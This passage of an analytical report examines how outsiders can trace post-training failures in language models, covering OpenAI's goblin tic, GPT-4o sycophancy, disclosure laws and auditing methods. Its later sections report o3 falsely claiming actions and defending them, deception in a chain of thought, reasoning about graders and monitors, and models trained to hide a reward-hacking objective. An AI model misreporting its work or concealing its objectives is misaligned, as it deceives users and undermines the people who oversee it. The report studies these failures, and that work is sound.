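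The number of datasets also matters, because 76.2% could mean 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210. If the reward had no bias for or against goblins and each dataset were equally likely to come out positive or negative, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. An audit of 50 independent signals would then have a roughly even chance of producing at least one such result by luck. With 210 datasets, luck could be ruled out. Even if the number was small, OpenAI has a good answer to this worry, because the traffic data had already made the Nerdy reward the main suspected cause.

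A harder problem is that answers containing "goblin" are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. It may have favoured those answers for their style rather than for the word itself. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing each "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answers again. This is easy for anyone who has the grader, but OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction may not matter much for explaining the habit, because training would make the word more common either way. It does matter for the repair, because a reward for the whole style may lead the model to overuse another word after "goblin" is removed.

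#### The spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model answered under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from outside that personality. The researchers therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In invented numbers, mentions might go from 20 to 60 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.2 to 0.6 without it. Both rates triple, though goblins remain rare without the prompt.

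OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers. This is plausible, because the same network produces both kinds of answer and reinforcement learning has no mechanism that confines a habit to the prompts where it was rewarded. But the two rates could also have risen together because of a common source, such as another reward in the same run that gave higher scores to whimsical metaphors. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would separate the two explanations.

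A feedback loop then reinforces the tic. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers reuse such outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to use the word. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found "many" examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

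After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. This drop is weak evidence about training, because OpenAI had changed the options available to users, not the model. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence. It never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so the habit had by then become part of the model's ordinary style.

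OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex telling the model to avoid the subject. Making both training changes at once was a sensible way to reduce the goblin mentions. But if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would not be clear whether the reward or the recycled examples had mattered more.

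### What outsiders guessed

The public came across the problem through the Codex instruction telling the model to avoid creatures. Exame's *OpenAI se mobiliza para conter interesse espontâneo do ChatGPT por goblins* (2026) reports that this line appeared four times in the source code. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* describes users whose OpenClaw agents, which take on a persona the user selects, had begun talking about goblins unprompted. Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers, found the same rise for GPT-5.5 in its own traffic. Arena pointed out that it gave the model no instruction about gremlins, so the Codex prompt could not be the source.

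A forum post, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, collected guesses about the cause. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of human raters had loved this style and that a quirk of training had overemphasised their feedback. Amanda Askell of Anthropic half-jokingly hoped the explanation was something similar. Some people suspected heavy training on code, because engineers like to talk about "cursed" behaviour, and others thought that goblins gave the model a safe way to reason about reward hacking.

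The post's author then tested five GPT versions through OpenAI's developer interface, running each prompt ten times. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. Asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending in "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. The author took these results as evidence against the idea that the goblins were an artefact of feedback training, and leaned slightly towards the idea that they came from a state that coding personas bring out. OpenAI later attributed them to a reward instead.

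The tests were reasonable for an hour's work but poorly suited to finding this habit. They used a high reasoning setting, while Exame reports that Arena had seen the rise especially without that mode. Most of the prompts asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor. Ten runs are also very few. If a model mentions goblins in one answer in a hundred, ten runs will miss it about 90% of the time, and zero mentions in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

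A line under the tests acknowledges that Alexander was right, and he mostly was. He identified the right kind of cause, a style that training over-rewarded. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention raters who liked goblins, and none of the guesses collected in the post named the personality feature. A rival company acting on Alexander's guess would have examined its raters' preferences and might never have checked the scores from a reward built for one optional personality.

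### How strong the two causal claims are

For GPT-4o, OpenAI published a judgement by people who had seen the records, but almost none of the evidence behind it. The claim is also hard to test because it concerns a combination of changes. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight training runs, and each further change would double that number. Leaving out one change at a time would take fewer runs, but OpenAI's list of changes includes the words "among others", so readers cannot tell how many.

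The goblin claim is better supported than the sycophancy claim, partly because the problem was easier to measure. A program can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers, but measuring sycophancy requires first defining it and building a test. OpenAI could also point to one signal and compare its scores directly.

Some links in the goblin explanation are stronger than others, however. The evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured outputs with creatures is good, if one trusts the company's unpublished data. It follows almost directly that the reward increased the habit under the Nerdy prompt, since reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The habit probably spread to other answers too, but this is less certain. The claim about recycling old outputs has the weakest support, because OpenAI doesn't say how many examples were affected or which model wrote them, and reports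 no retraining without them. It also never explains why the reward favoured creatures, which is what another developer building a playful persona would most want to know.

The blogger Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, also complains that OpenAI does not give absolute rates, confidence intervals, the variation across types of task, or an estimate of how much the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data each contributed. Estimates of those contributions would give other developers a rough idea of how much of each it takes to cause such a failure. But they would come from one company's pipeline, and OpenAI has not published an ablation to support them for either failure.

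### The records, and who could repeat each step

The table lists the records needed to trace a failure. Some of the GPT-4o entries are inferences from OpenAI's claims, since it did not describe its procedure. The last column covers a rival developer studying its *own* models. A rival studying OpenAI's models is in the same position as the researcher.

| Step | Case | Record needed | User | Researcher with model access only | Rival, on its own models |
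| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the fault | Both | Complaints, testers' notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure it across versions | Both | Production logs or saved versions | No | Partly | Yes |
| Find the setting where it clusters | Goblins | Logs labelled by personality | No | Partly | Yes |
| List what changed in training | GPT-4o | Change log, results of separate tests | No | No | Yes |
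| Show that a signal lost influence | GPT-4o | Reward weights before and after, scores during training | No | No | Yes |
| Show that a signal favours the fault | Goblins | Training outputs with the score from each signal | No | No | Yes |
| Follow the spread | Goblins | Samples from training, with and without the personality prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Find recycled examples | Goblins | Fine-tuning data, with the origin of each example | No | No | Partly |
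| Remove the ingredient and retrain | Neither published | The full pipeline and enough computing power | No | No | Yes |

Both investigations began with user complaints. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against mentioning goblins, so users can see how GPT-5.5 behaves without it. This tests the patch but reveals nothing about the training. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed public complaints about models from eight developers and concluded that user reports cannot isolate the training mechanisms inside a service.

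A researcher with model access can also run thousands of prompts instead of ten, compare the versions still available, and try a Nerdy-style system prompt. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and affirmed false beliefs more often. This shows that training for warmth can produce something like the April failure, but not that it caused the problem in OpenAI's update, because the researchers added the warmth training themselves.

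A rival has its own training records only if it kept them. Many developers may have discarded the individual scores after a run, and without those scores they can't compare answers to the same task. "Partly" in the table refers to examples that came from another company's model, whose training records the rival doesn't have.

The goblin report is more useful to such a rival because it describes a procedure. Any developer with saved outputs can do this without OpenAI's data: choose a suspicious habit, pair up answers to the same task, and see which of its reward signals scores the answer with the habit higher. The GPT-4o report contains a warning about user clicks and mentions a primary signal whose content is unknown. How far a rival can act on that depends on what it knows about its own signals.

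## What developers publish about post-training, by choice and under law

OpenAI wrote its posts about flattery and goblins because something had gone wrong. Otherwise, rivals learn about a company's post-training mainly from the documents released with a new model. A company that only sells access to its model usually publishes a system card, which covers test results and safety measures. A company that lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, often adds a technical report on how it built the model. A few groups also release their training data, their code and a saved copy of the model from each stage. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require documents too, but some of those documents go only to a regulator or an auditor.

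### How open the companies are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a team mostly from American universities, scores each company's disclosures against 100 indicators worth one point each. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on the flagship models they had in May 2025. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each.

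The 17-point drop overstates the change, because the two editions used different indicators. Only nine stayed the same. The team derived 36 from old ones, wrote 55 new ones, and made several of the standards stricter. It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four were below average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Without the four newcomers, the average would be about 49. In 2024, 14 companies wrote reports for the team, often including facts they had never published before. Only seven did in 2025, and the team had to search public sources for information on the other six.

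Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and no longer did in 2025, and fewer companies than before described their training stages. (The journal version, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), is the same study and not a newer edition.)

About a dozen of the indicators concern post-training. The table shows those for which the study reports how many companies qualified.

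| Indicator | What earns the point | Companies, out of 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model stages | A clear and complete description of every training stage | About half |
| Model objectives | What each stage optimised, was meant to do, or changed | About half |
| Model dependencies | The models it derives from, and how (for example by distillation) | 7 |
| Capabilities taxonomy | A list of the abilities that post-training specifically targeted | 7 |
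| Mitigations taxonomy | A list of the safety measures in post-training | 8 |
| Mitigations mapped to risks | Which measure addresses which risk | 5 |
| Mitigations efficacy | Test results for those measures | 3 |
| Code access | Code with which others can train and run the model | 1 |

Other indicators cover the origin of human-written examples, the instructions their writers received, data from the company's own users, and model-generated data.

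None of the 100 indicators covers reward signals, their weights, the graders or the RL environments. The closest is "model objectives". In the team's sample of a good answer, reinforcement learning from human feedback "aligns model outputs with human preference judgments". A company could earn the point by publishing that sentence, and a rival still couldn't tell whether the judgments came from paid raters or from users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

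The indicators on data have a similar weakness. They cover the five largest sources of each kind by volume, which suits pretraining, where volume matters most. But a company that generated a trillion words of practice text for pretraining could fill its list of synthetic sources without naming the model that wrote its preference pairs. Those pairs might have much more influence on whether the finished model flatters people.

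A high score does not prove that outsiders could trace a failure. IBM got its point for code, for instance, but the rules allow the released code to differ from the code the company used internally. IBM may well publish more than the indicators require. Wan and colleagues take the gap between IBM and the rest as a sign that openness is largely a company's own choice, which seems right for most of the indicators. The gap is weaker evidence about the most expensive models, because a company that has spent far more than IBM on its recipe has more to lose by publishing it. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments.

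The Index also leaves out nonprofit developers, including Ai2, the research institute behind OLMo and Tülu. Much of the evidence on sycophancy in the earlier sections came from Ai2's open pipelines.

### Reward signals

OpenAI's system card for o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, states that the company's o-series models are "trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The statement is quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which collects OpenAI's disclosures on each indicator in the Index. It doesn't specify what the reinforcement learning rewarded. OpenAI could have scored only the final answer, or some mix of the answer, the reasoning and the results of software tests. If one developer publishes a description like this and its model later starts to cheat, another developer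 can't check whether its own training uses the same method, because the description fits almost any reasoning model.

The o3 card is more specific about the purpose of the model's safety training. OpenAI reports that it changed post-training so that the model would refuse high-risk biological requests and still answer harmless ones. It also reports teaching the model an "instruction hierarchy", an order of priority for instructions from different sources. The card doesn't explain the methods used for either. If the biological training made a model refuse ordinary chemistry questions, another developer would want to know whether the example refusals or a reward for refusing had caused the problem, because each would need a different fix.

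These safety measures are also the closest thing in a system card to a list of offsetting signals, but companies list only measures against risks they have already identified. In the shop example, B used a small penalty for unsupported praise to make answers drier. B would have no reason to list it as a safety measure, so a reader of B's system card would not learn that the penalty was suppressing sycophancy.

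OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o failure contains more about its rewards than the o3 card does. It lists the kinds of signal the company combines and identifies the one it had just added. OpenAI could evidently publish that much without revealing the signals' weights. Other developers would have found the list more useful before the failure, when they could have compared it with their own.

Open weights do not fill this gap. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and test how it behaves, but the weights contain no record of the rewards used to train them. A good technical report can reveal more about training. The *Marco DeepResearch* report, for example, names both models that served as graders, so another team can see whether it uses the same ones.

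### Data mixes

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, also from 2025, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists the sources as public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and "data we generated internally at Anthropic". The Index team gave Anthropic the point for naming its methods. OpenAI got no point for its equivalent passage on o3, which mentions "diverse datasets" and groups users, human trainers and researchers in one phrase.

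Even the better of the two descriptions doesn't link data sources to training stages. Conversations that users opted to share could have served as pretraining text, example answers to imitate, or a source of preferences, and each use carries a different risk. If A traced its sycophancy to users' preferences, B would need to know whether it had used such data in the same way. The card also doesn't show how much of the training data came from each source.

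The last item on Anthropic's list, "data we generated internally," leaves the question of distillation open. It could mean example answers by an earlier Claude, practice problems, or pairs of answers for preference tuning. The phrase would also have accurately described the goblin-filled examples that OpenAI found in its own fine-tuning data.

Google's Gemini 2.5 got four points on the 12 indicators about acquiring data, Claude 4 got three and OpenAI's o3 got one. OpenAI got its point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it, and it got no others on the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other inputs to training. It did not disclose which of its products had supplied usage data for o3, in the same year that it partly blamed users' clicks for the flattery in GPT-4o.

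Google was less open about which models Gemini 2.5 derives from. Gemini got none of the four points for basic model information, one of which is for naming those models. DeepSeek-R1 got three of those four points but only two of the 12 on acquiring data, fewer than Gemini, whose weights are not public. A developer checking whether its own data resembled DeepSeek's would therefore have had less information than one might expect from a model with open weights.

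The public description of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs is usable because it gives the size and origin of each block. B could count how many of its own pairs came from a similar process, and researchers could train on one block at a time, as they did in the sycophancy study described earlier. Both uses require the data itself, or at least a list that links each example to its source, so a longer system card of the usual kind would not be enough.

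### RL environments

Developers publish least about the tasks their models practise on. When OpenAI presented o3, it wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" through reinforcement learning. The statement omits the baseline for that increase, which tasks the model practised on, who wrote them, and whether the model could edit the tests that graded it. A rival investigating reward hacking would begin with those questions about the tasks and tests. The Index team concluded that the passage contained no substantive information about training stages.

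OpenAI also offered its launch post as a description of what o3's training had focused on. The post describes the model's strong performance in coding, mathematics, science and visual tasks. The team gave no point for this because the post lists what the model does well, not what OpenAI trained it to do. Even an answer that earned the point would have been of limited use here. The team's sample answer lists areas such as "coding ability" and "tool-use", and B could guess without a disclosure that A trains its model to write code.

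DeepSeek revealed how it divided computing power among its teams. Readers can use such a figure to estimate how much effort went into post-training as a whole, but not how much went into one flawed environment.

This silence is more serious because suppliers sell some environments to several developers at once. Two developers could have bought the same flawed task, and no one could tell from their public documents. Among the scored companies, only IBM disclosed whom it licensed data from, and it is unclear whether a company would count an environment as licensed data.

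No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. That omission affects outsiders' comparisons of how much models cheat. ImpossibleBench, for example, alters tasks from two public coding benchmarks. If one model was trained on the original tasks and another wasn't, they may behave differently on the altered ones for reasons that have little to do with the rewards used in their training.

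OpenAI could have published more about how o3's behaviour developed. According to the system card, the company ran evaluations throughout training and on intermediate copies of the post-trained model. METR received early copies as well as the final candidates for its own tests. A table of results for each copy would have shown when in training a fault appeared, without revealing any tasks.

### What the European Union requires

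Of the laws considered here, the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering reward design. Its *Annex XI* lists what the documentation of a general-purpose model must contain, including the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Read literally, that last phrase includes the reward.

The Transparency Chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how signatories can meet these duties and comes with a standard *Model Documentation Form*. (The chapter's vice-chair, Rishi Bommasani, is also one of the Index's authors.) The form has a field for the training process, with a recommended length of 400 words, and one for the reasons behind the main choices, with a recommended length of 200. The instructions include a sample answer for a model "post-trained on a dataset of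 human preferences for 10 epochs", where an epoch is one pass through the data.

That sample describes one training input in broad terms and only partly states how much of it was used. It doesn't show whose preferences were used, how heavily they were weighted against other signals, or what else in the training might have limited a failure. Suppose a developer in OpenAI's position wrote that it had combined several reward signals, including user feedback, to make the model more helpful. This could have been true both before and after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A regulator who compared the two versions of the form would have had no reason to suspect that the weighting had changed.

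The form's figures for data size are also too coarse to help with post-training. Developers report the total number of data points to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, to two significant figures. The form's example is 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and at that size one rounding step is a trillion tokens. If each of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs ran to 1,000 tokens, which is an assumption but a reasonable one, the whole set would total 260 million tokens, and nearly 4,000 such sets would fit into one rounding step.

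The field on how the developer obtained its data is more promising. It covers the people and resources used to annotate data, and the models and methods used to generate synthetic data. If A and B had both trained on answers from the same third model, their forms could show this, provided both filled in the field carefully. The "model dependencies" field probably would not show it, because it covers only models made by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier one, and a model can learn from another's outputs without being a modification of it.

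Customers who build products on the model see less of the form, though the developer must give them their part without waiting for a request. That part includes the model dependencies, tick-boxes for the types of data source (such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data), and a general description of how the developer cleaned and processed the data. It omits the training process, the reasons for design choices and the methods of obtaining data. A company worried about inheriting a fault from its supplier's model therefore learns little beyond which earlier model, if any, the supplier modified and whether user data went in.

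The AI Office and national authorities can see the fuller version, but only if the AI Office requests it. Each request must give a legal basis and a purpose, and it can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. In principle, the AI Office could request both A's and B's forms after A's failure and compare them, which neither company could do alone. The wording does not settle whether A's failure would make B's form strictly necessary. If the Office found a match, its duty to protect trade secrets would limit what it could tell B about A's training, but it could still ask B specific questions about B's own training.

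The public gets a separate document, a summary of the content used in training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* says the summary should list the main data collections and describe other sources in narrative form. Its intended readers include copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer used their work. A list of training content wouldn't show how a grader scored the model's answers, which copyright holders have no particular need to know.

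The Code's safety chapter is more likely to lead companies or regulators to ask whether a failure came from a shared method. Signatories must revisit their risk justifications after a serious incident with a similar model, and a regulator could reasonably ask a company what it checked before concluding that it was unaffected.

### What American states require

In the United States, the states have legislated first. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive law on the safety and transparency of the most powerful models. The law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, and its main addition is a compulsory audit.

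The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but developers don't have to describe their post-training. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any restrictions and contact details. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

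Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. This narrow definition would almost certainly exclude sycophancy like GPT-4o's and a coding agent that rewrites its tests to get a better score.

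#### If A's failure happened in Illinois

A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Most kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count without causing such harm. A severe case of reward hacking could qualify, but only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

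If A's model met that description, A would have to report the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A would not have to give a cause, which is sensible because the report is due within three days and OpenAI needed months to explain the goblins. If A later traced the failure to a grader, it could amend its report but would not have to.

B would be unlikely to hear about it through official channels. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The agency may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention other developers. From January 2029, the agency will publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. If that report recorded two cases of deceptive behaviour, for example, B still would not know what to look for in its own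 training.

#### What an auditor could see

From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must publish a safety framework and, every year, hire an independent auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted in July that no other AI law in the country required third-party audits, so two California bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405, had not created such a duty by then. Virginia has asked officials to study whether independent verification bodies are feasible, and a draft federal bill would require the government to license them.

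The auditor gets access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read these on the developer's premises and take no copies. Whether this access extends to reward scores and training logs depends on what the developer has promised, because the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. Suppose A states in its framework that engineers search every grader for loopholes before a training run. The auditor would then have good grounds to ask for the results of those searches, and perhaps for the graders too. If A states only that post-training reduces dangerous behaviour, the auditor has much less to verify, and A could argue that the auditor doesn't need to see the rewards.

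This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk gives them another, since vague statements are seldom false. But the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the information it reviewed. An auditor who received only general descriptions would have to say so in the report.

The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets, which would normally include the design of its rewards, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the removed text for five years, and the full audit report until five years after the model goes out of use. These rules do not require it to keep the reward scores from training, so an investigator could find that the audit report still exists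 but the evidence behind it does not.

### Who receives what

The table covers developers that keep their pipelines closed. The public can directly examine the training data and saved copies of OLMo and Tülu.

| Audience | Reward signals | Data mix | RL environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Broad aims; a few named signals after some failures | Types of source, seldom with shares or training stages | Subject areas at most |
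| Customers in the EU | Same as the public | Types of source and a general account of data processing | Same as the public |
| EU regulators, on request | A general account of what training optimises for, within a field of about 400 words | How the developer obtained its data, the total size, and the models that generated synthetic data | No separate field |
| Illinois regulators | No required description | No required description | No required description |
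| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Whatever is reasonably necessary to check compliance | Same test | Same test |
| Rival developer | Same as the public | Same as the public, or as a customer if it builds on the model | Same as the public |

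## What outsiders can establish without training records

Public documents seldom describe a model's rewards or RL environments, so outside researchers have to use other evidence to explain a failure. They can prompt the model and, if the developer has released the weights, examine its internals. They can also add the suspected cause to another model's training and see whether the same failure appears. Most of their findings identify possible causes of a failure without establishing what caused it at a particular company.

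### Guessing the cause from behaviour

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, such as running code on a laptop, and tended to defend these claims when challenged. Transluce suggested several possible causes. Some, such as the tendency to make up plausible facts, apply to any language model, while others concern how OpenAI trains and runs its reasoning models.

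One suggestion was that o3's reinforcement learning had rewarded correct final answers. A model trained this way gets no reward for admitting that it can't do something, but a confident guess is rewarded when it happens to be right. Another suggestion was that o3 can't access its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's system removes the model's private chain of thought before the next turn, so if a user then asks how the model got its result, it may invent a story.

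Transluce could not test the suggestion about rewards, because it could only send prompts to o3 and read the answers. A proper test would require training two copies of the model, rewarding only one for admitting that it can't do a task, and comparing how often each makes false claims. The suggestion about lost reasoning is easier to test from outside. A researcher could ask an open reasoning model the same follow-up question with its earlier reasoning kept and with it removed. But lost reasoning can't explain a false claim that the model makes in the same turn as the reasoning.

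Halstead and Westover suspect a different part of OpenAI's training, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They gave o3-mini, a smaller model, requests such as working through a piece of code exactly as written and reporting the result. On some difficult requests, the model claimed to have done the work, and they frequently found deliberate deception in its chain of thought. They argue that deliberative alignment could have caused this, and they also list rival explanations and experiments that could distinguish between them. Since o3 and o3-mini are different models, their explanation and Transluce's could both be right.

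OpenAI's later paper *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) shows when o3 acquired a related habit. It examines copies of the model saved during one stretch of RL, before any safety training. The copies saved later reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor them, beyond anything in the task's scenario. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model verbalised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. One test sets an impossible coding job to see whether the model will falsely claim to have finished it. Late in this stretch of RL, the model reasoned about grading or oversight in 62.1% of its attempts at that job, and the released model still did so in 58.3%.

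Reasoning about graders grew more common in o3 while OpenAI was training it to be more capable, which fits Transluce's suspicion about rewards. But OpenAI did not test whether changing the reward changed this behavior, and reasoning about graders isn't the same as inventing past actions. OpenAI could read the full chain of thought, which outsiders could not, and still couldn't tell from it why the model misbehaved in these tests. An outsider who sees only the answers is unlikely to do better.

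### Finding an objective that someone planted

An inspection method is easier to judge when researchers have planted the fault themselves, because they know the right answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) used invented documents to give a model a reward-hacking objective, then trained it to conceal that objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

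Three out of four is encouraging, but the exercise covered only one model and four teams, and a team can't repeat it once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time, and built 56 models for it to examine, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or hard-coding the answers to software tests. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. It knew that it was looking for a planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

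| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

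Three techniques can bring out things that a model has learned to hide when it speaks as an assistant. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the *user's* next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. These techniques helped only when a second AI model produced many varied prompts. Investigators that had to write the prompts themselves did no better than with chat alone.

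Access to the model's internals gave the investigator limited help. It raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On models with the stronger kind, the success rate was three to four points lower than with ordinary chat. Some tools produced false leads. The honesty tool, for example, often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

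The investigator also sometimes failed to use good evidence. In a model that hard-coded test answers, one tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues say their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because a single behaviour instilled by brief training can leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges more diffusely.

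Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents that described the behaviour. The investigator got full credit for naming the behaviour, so even a perfect score would not have shown how it got into the model. An audit like this might find a hidden tendency to flatter in developer A's model, but developer B would still not know which part of its own training to check.

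In one case, though, the evidence led back to the training data. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools for looking inside the models helped the investigator, but when asked to write user messages, the models wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in their training material had. With this technique, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

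### Recovering training data from the weights

If a developer releases a model's weights both before and after fine-tuning, researchers can try to work out what data it used in between. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start from the difference between the two sets of weights. They then go through a large collection of public text. For each passage, they calculate the direction in which training on it would push the original model, and they select passages whose combined push points towards the final model:

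choose the set of passages that maximises the sum of push(passage) · (final weights − original weights)

Suppose a model had only two weights and fine-tuning moved them by (3, 1). A passage that pushes them by (1, 0) scores 3, one that pushes them by (0, 1) scores 1, and one that pushes them by (−1, 0) scores −3. Taking the highest-scoring passages tends to produce near-duplicates, and on one test it did worse than choosing at random, so the method evaluates each new passage together with those already selected.

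To check the result, Morris and colleagues trained a fresh model on the selected passages and compared it with models trained on random passages and on the real data. The first three rows of the table show how often a model put a text in the right category. The last row gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real text better. The final column is calculated from the others.

| Test | Random passages | Selected passages | Real data | Share of the gap closed |
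| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| Film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |
| Web text, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 78% |

The passages selected in the last row, which looks like the best result, hardly resembled the real training text. Their measured distance from it was 1.329, against 1.331 for random passages, and the overlap in vocabulary did not improve at all. The method had instead found substitute text that produces a similar model. This is useful for copying a model but much less useful for tracing a fault, because two quite different training texts could push the weights in the same direction.

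The experiments were also much simpler than commercial post-training. Morris and colleagues used GPT-2 and small Llama models, fine-tuned them once on 10,000 short texts, and assumed that the investigator knew the training algorithm and the number of steps. A commercial model may go through several stages, and the difference in weights combines the effects of all of them. RL may leave no fixed set of example answers to recover, since the model writes its own. Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as GPT-4o.

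A less ambitious goal is to identify the subject of the fine-tuning data. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method might show that a company had trained on medical conversations, for instance, but not how it had scored them.

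### Measuring how far a model follows its grader

Researchers have also tried to measure what RL taught a model to pursue. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

They began with a harmless choice of coding style. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact form called a comprehension. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward comprehensions while the developer wants loops, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote ordinary programs, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions:

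grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when the developer wants them

If the rates were 80% and 30%, for example, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Setting the two against each other matters because repeated mentions of comprehensions in the documents could by themselves lead a model to use more of them.

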